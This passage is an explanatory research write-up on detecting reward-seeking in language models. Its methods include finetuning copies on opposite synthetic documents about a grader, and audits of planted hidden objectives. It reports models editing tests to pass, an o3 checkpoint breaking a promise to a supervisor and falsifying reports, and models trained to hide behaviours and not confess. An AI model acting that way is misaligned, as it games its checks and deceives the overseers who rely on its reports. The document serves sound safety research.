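Similarly, if developers grade a language model's code by running tests on it, the model may learn to write correct code or to do whatever the grader checks for.

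Varying the training tasks may not help if a model has learned to seek high marks from its grader. An agent that has learned to run right will miss a coin placed on the left, so training can penalise it. But if the developers change what the grader rewards, a model that seeks high marks and works out the change will adapt to it and keep its high marks.

The team's longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), counts a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, so earning a high score isn't enough. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, but nothing suggests that it had any concept of a grader. Reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) can also be a narrow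 habit, such as setting every difficult test to be skipped.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI give an example of reward-seeking in an intermediate version of o3. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The example is hand-picked, and the model could have read the metadata as an instruction. A better test would change the model's belief about the grader without putting anything in the prompt.

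### Training opposite beliefs into two copies

The researchers' method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, starts with a choice that has no correct answer, such as how to build a list in Python. A programmer can use a one-line form, called a comprehension, or a longer loop.

A language model first writes documents set in a fictional world, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. Half of them imply that OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions, and the other half that users prefer loops. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. Both then solve the same programming tasks, from prompts that mention neither preference.

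The first copy will write more comprehensions than the second if the model follows the grader, and fewer if it follows users. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer. They never show a model acting on those preferences, because the copies could then just imitate that model. An earlier experiment by Anthropic also trained models on two opposed sets of documents, but one set described Claude itself as frequently reward hacking and the other described it as never doing so.

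Højmark and colleagues first tried documents about a single authority, but this failed. They gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Documents about only a grader could mislead in the same way, since a model that aims only to please users might infer that users like what the grader likes. Documents that also give users the opposite preference prevent that inference.

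The result is a difference in log-odds. If *R*₁ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the rate when the other authority does,

gap = log [*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − log [*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Log-odds are useful here because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93% are both about 0.4 in log-odds. But log-odds can make small changes near the extremes look large, so the researchers repeated their main comparison with plain differences in rates and found the same trend.

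### Why the prompt is not enough

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but the claims are false and often absurd, and a model may not believe that leadership has a policy on quotation marks. A prompt in which the grader and the user want different things also looks like a test. In one of the published examples, a model sides with the user because it thinks graders will reward this. The experiment would count the model as loyal to the user, although it is seeking reward.

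OpenAI researchers had a similar difficulty reading o3's reasoning. By the end of training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that they couldn't tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt version anyway. It correctly identified preferences that they had assigned through a persona, and it detected some reward-seeking in o3. However, the gap did not grow between an early and a late stage of training, and on many comparisons it shrank. They argue against the prompt version partly because this contradicts the trend they expected, which is a weak reason to prefer the method that confirms the trend. A stronger reason is that the result depended on where the conflict appeared, which makes the prompt version an unsound basis for comparing models. GPT-5.5 moved clearly towards the grader when the conflict was in the developer's instructions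 and only weakly when it was in the user's message, while the o3 versions showed larger gaps with the user's message.

### Models with a known loyalty

The researchers tested their method on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known objective or trait. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each, they instructed the model to serve that authority, kept the runs in which it did so, removed the instruction from its written reasoning and trained it on the edited runs.

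On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the model trained to please the grader wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader preferred them than if users did.

The results for the model trained to please users were less convincing, because its average gap slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, since gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this training had worked least well. Compared with the original model, the gap still moved towards users on all four sets. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority it favours overall.

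Besides changing the models' beliefs, the documents made them less likely to side with their own authority, so the models weren't quite the ones the researchers set out to measure. In a separate test, the three models took their own authority's side in 67% to 72% of trials before reading the documents. Afterwards they did so in 37% to 46%, which was still about three times as often as they took either of the other sides.

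Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks with a grader that accepted any solution that passed its tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python tasks, averaging the results over the three authorities they set against the grader.

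| Shift towards the grader's preference on comprehensions | Original model | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of cheating wouldn't produce this shift. Redwood's researchers had also noticed that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b. The figures cover one stylistic choice on one set of tasks, but gaps favouring the grader were generally larger on the other sets too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 in a test about keeping promises, where it almost never used one of the measured styles.

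### The grader's influence during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. All four came from a run that trained o3 to be more capable, without safety training. The researchers used three stylistic choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, which required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint. They measured the code's style on 14 sets of tasks.

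On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The estimated probability that the advantage had increased between the first and last checkpoint rounded to 1.000 for all three. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything in its documents.

The trend varied by task. On the short Python tasks, the grader clearly gained on all three rivals. On longer programming exercises, the probability that it had gained was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival. On tasks combined with an ethical dilemma, the grader probably lost ground to users, with a probability of 0.17 that it had gained. The researchers don't know why these tasks differ. All the evidence about the trend comes from a single training run.

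A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to edit a file to finish a programming task, but it could get permission to use the editing tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one condition, the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. The other condition reversed these preferences.

| Broke the promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
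|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. Each rate comes from roughly 300 runs, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

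The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% rate is not evidence that the documents taught it to lie. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest whatever the grader rewarded. This would affect the rates in both conditions, so the gap between them is better evidence than either rate alone.

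The documents about honesty also described situations much like the test, in which a rule blocks a task and an agent can secretly break the rule. The style experiments are a harder test of whether a belief about the grader carries over to new situations, but they matter less for safety.

### Other explanations for the rise

The late checkpoint may follow the grader more because it recalls the documents better. Its written reasoning referred to them more often, and at every checkpoint almost all of these references were to the grader. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks and followed it, but did not recall the leadership's preference for double ones, so it was not choosing between the two.

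Højmark and colleagues answer this by looking only at runs where the model, in its reasoning, correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and confused none. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each rival. This helps, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks the filter kept no more than 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and it didn't require the model to recall both authorities' preferences.

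Selective memory may itself be a sign of a model's preferences. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership gave the right answer only 27% of the time when asked what European law preferred, and often gave the leadership's preference instead. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about European law, it was right every time. So it could learn the fact, but a rival preference interfered. If something similar happened to o3, its remembering the grader and forgetting everyone else would be part of its reward-seeking.

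Another objection is that the model may prefer to write good code. One of the documents describes graders as treating comprehensions as "a strong signal of Python expertise", which would give any model with that preference a reason to use them. The researchers suggest testing cases where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not yet done so. They point out that the grader's advantage also grew on most of the tasks that placed the code in an ethical conflict. The promise-breaking result is stronger evidence against this objection, because a preference for good code gives a model no reason to lie less when it believes that graders reward honesty.

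Leadership policies on quotation marks are easy to disbelieve. The o3 checkpoints also had no safety training, which might have taught them to give more weight to their developer, so a finished model could behave differently. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, already leaned towards the grader before any further training, so the tendency isn't limited to unfinished models.

The method may stop working if models learn to recognise planted beliefs. The researchers searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of doubt and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. They could detect only doubts the models expressed, and they are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models. They revised the documents and training procedure many times before getting reliable results. If the method found no gap in a new model, this could mean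 either that the model was not seeking reward or that the procedure had failed.

### Reward as an end or as a means

A large gap doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value high marks for their own sake, or it may seek them to protect some other goal that it expects its developers would change if its marks were low. The definition of reward-seeking covers both motives, and both predict the same behaviour while the grader has power over the model.

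The difference would matter once the grader's scores stopped affecting training, because a model that wants to avoid modification would then have no reason to please the grader. An experimenter could add documents stating that the grader still scores every answer but that developers no longer train on the scores. If the gap disappeared, the model was probably using reward as a means. If it remained, the model might value the scores themselves, or it might be following a habit learned when they did affect training.

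### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers need a hypothesis before they can use contrastive finetuning, because they have to choose which authorities to compare. Auditors usually start without one. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give recipes higher marks for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

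The four teams knew nothing about the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three of them found it, according to an abstract on the website of MATS, a research fellowship programme. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke behaviour that would reveal the objective, and looking for interpretable patterns in the model's internal activity. All three had access to the training data, which contained direct evidence of the objective, so an auditor with only the finished model would have a harder task.

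The model could exploit each bias out of a separate habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, or it could have learned to do whatever it believes reward models like. Withholding some biases from the second stage of training separates these possibilities, much as moving the coin does. If the model exploits a bias it has only read about, separate habits aren't enough to explain its behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and concluded from generalisation tests that the model had internalised the objective.

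More recent methods look for what finetuning changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next words before and after finetuning. On the model with 52 biases, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. "AI" also ranked highly, which pointed to the common theme. The method works without a guess about the objective, but it requires a copy of the model from before finetuning. A conspicuous word is also easier to notice than a preference about outcomes that a model could describe in many ways.

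One hidden objective is too few to show whether an auditing method works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess when asked. They also built an AI agent that audits these models with different sets of tools, to find out which help most. The 14 behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties. Many are closer to habits than to objectives. A model that invents citations, for instance, needn't favour any outcome. They also trained the models to play a fictional system called PRISM-4, so an auditor who finds a hidden loyalty may have found a trait of that character.

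Planted behaviours may be easier to find than preferences that arise in ordinary training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) found that finetuning had changed the AuditBench models' weights mostly along one direction. Isolating that direction was especially effective at exposing behaviours that came from synthetic documents. A preference that builds up over months of training on many tasks may have no such direction. An essay from Redwood Research argues that success in auditing games is not strong evidence that an alignment test is reliable. These games show that a method can find what another team planted, but how far that result applies to a real model depends on how closely the model's misbehaviour would resemble the planted kind.

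### Recovering a known reward

Joselowitz and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models whose training rewards were known, so the recovered reward can be compared with the original.

A simple case shows what that comparison can establish. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If *λ* is the strength of the penalty and training finds the best possible compromise, then for any two answers A and B to the same prompt,

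log-odds after training = log-odds before training + [*R*(A) − *R*(B)] / *λ*

As in the insult example, the earlier tendency is the intercept, and the reward adds to it.

Suppose a model answers politely 30% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, and rudely otherwise. The log-odds of politeness have risen by 3.0. If *λ* is 0.1, the model behaves as if politeness had earned 0.30 more reward than rudeness. If the grader actually gave politeness 0.50 more, the model should now be polite about 98% of the time, so training has moved it in the right direction but not far enough.

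The comparison covers only answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to the reward for every answer to one question changes nothing in the equation, so the recovered reward can't show whether the model would rather face that question than another. The result also depends on which answers the researcher compares. If all the polite answers in training were short, a reward for brevity would explain the change in the model as well as a reward for politeness would. A close match with the original reward on similar answers would not show which of the two the model had learned. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to include long polite answers and short rude ones.
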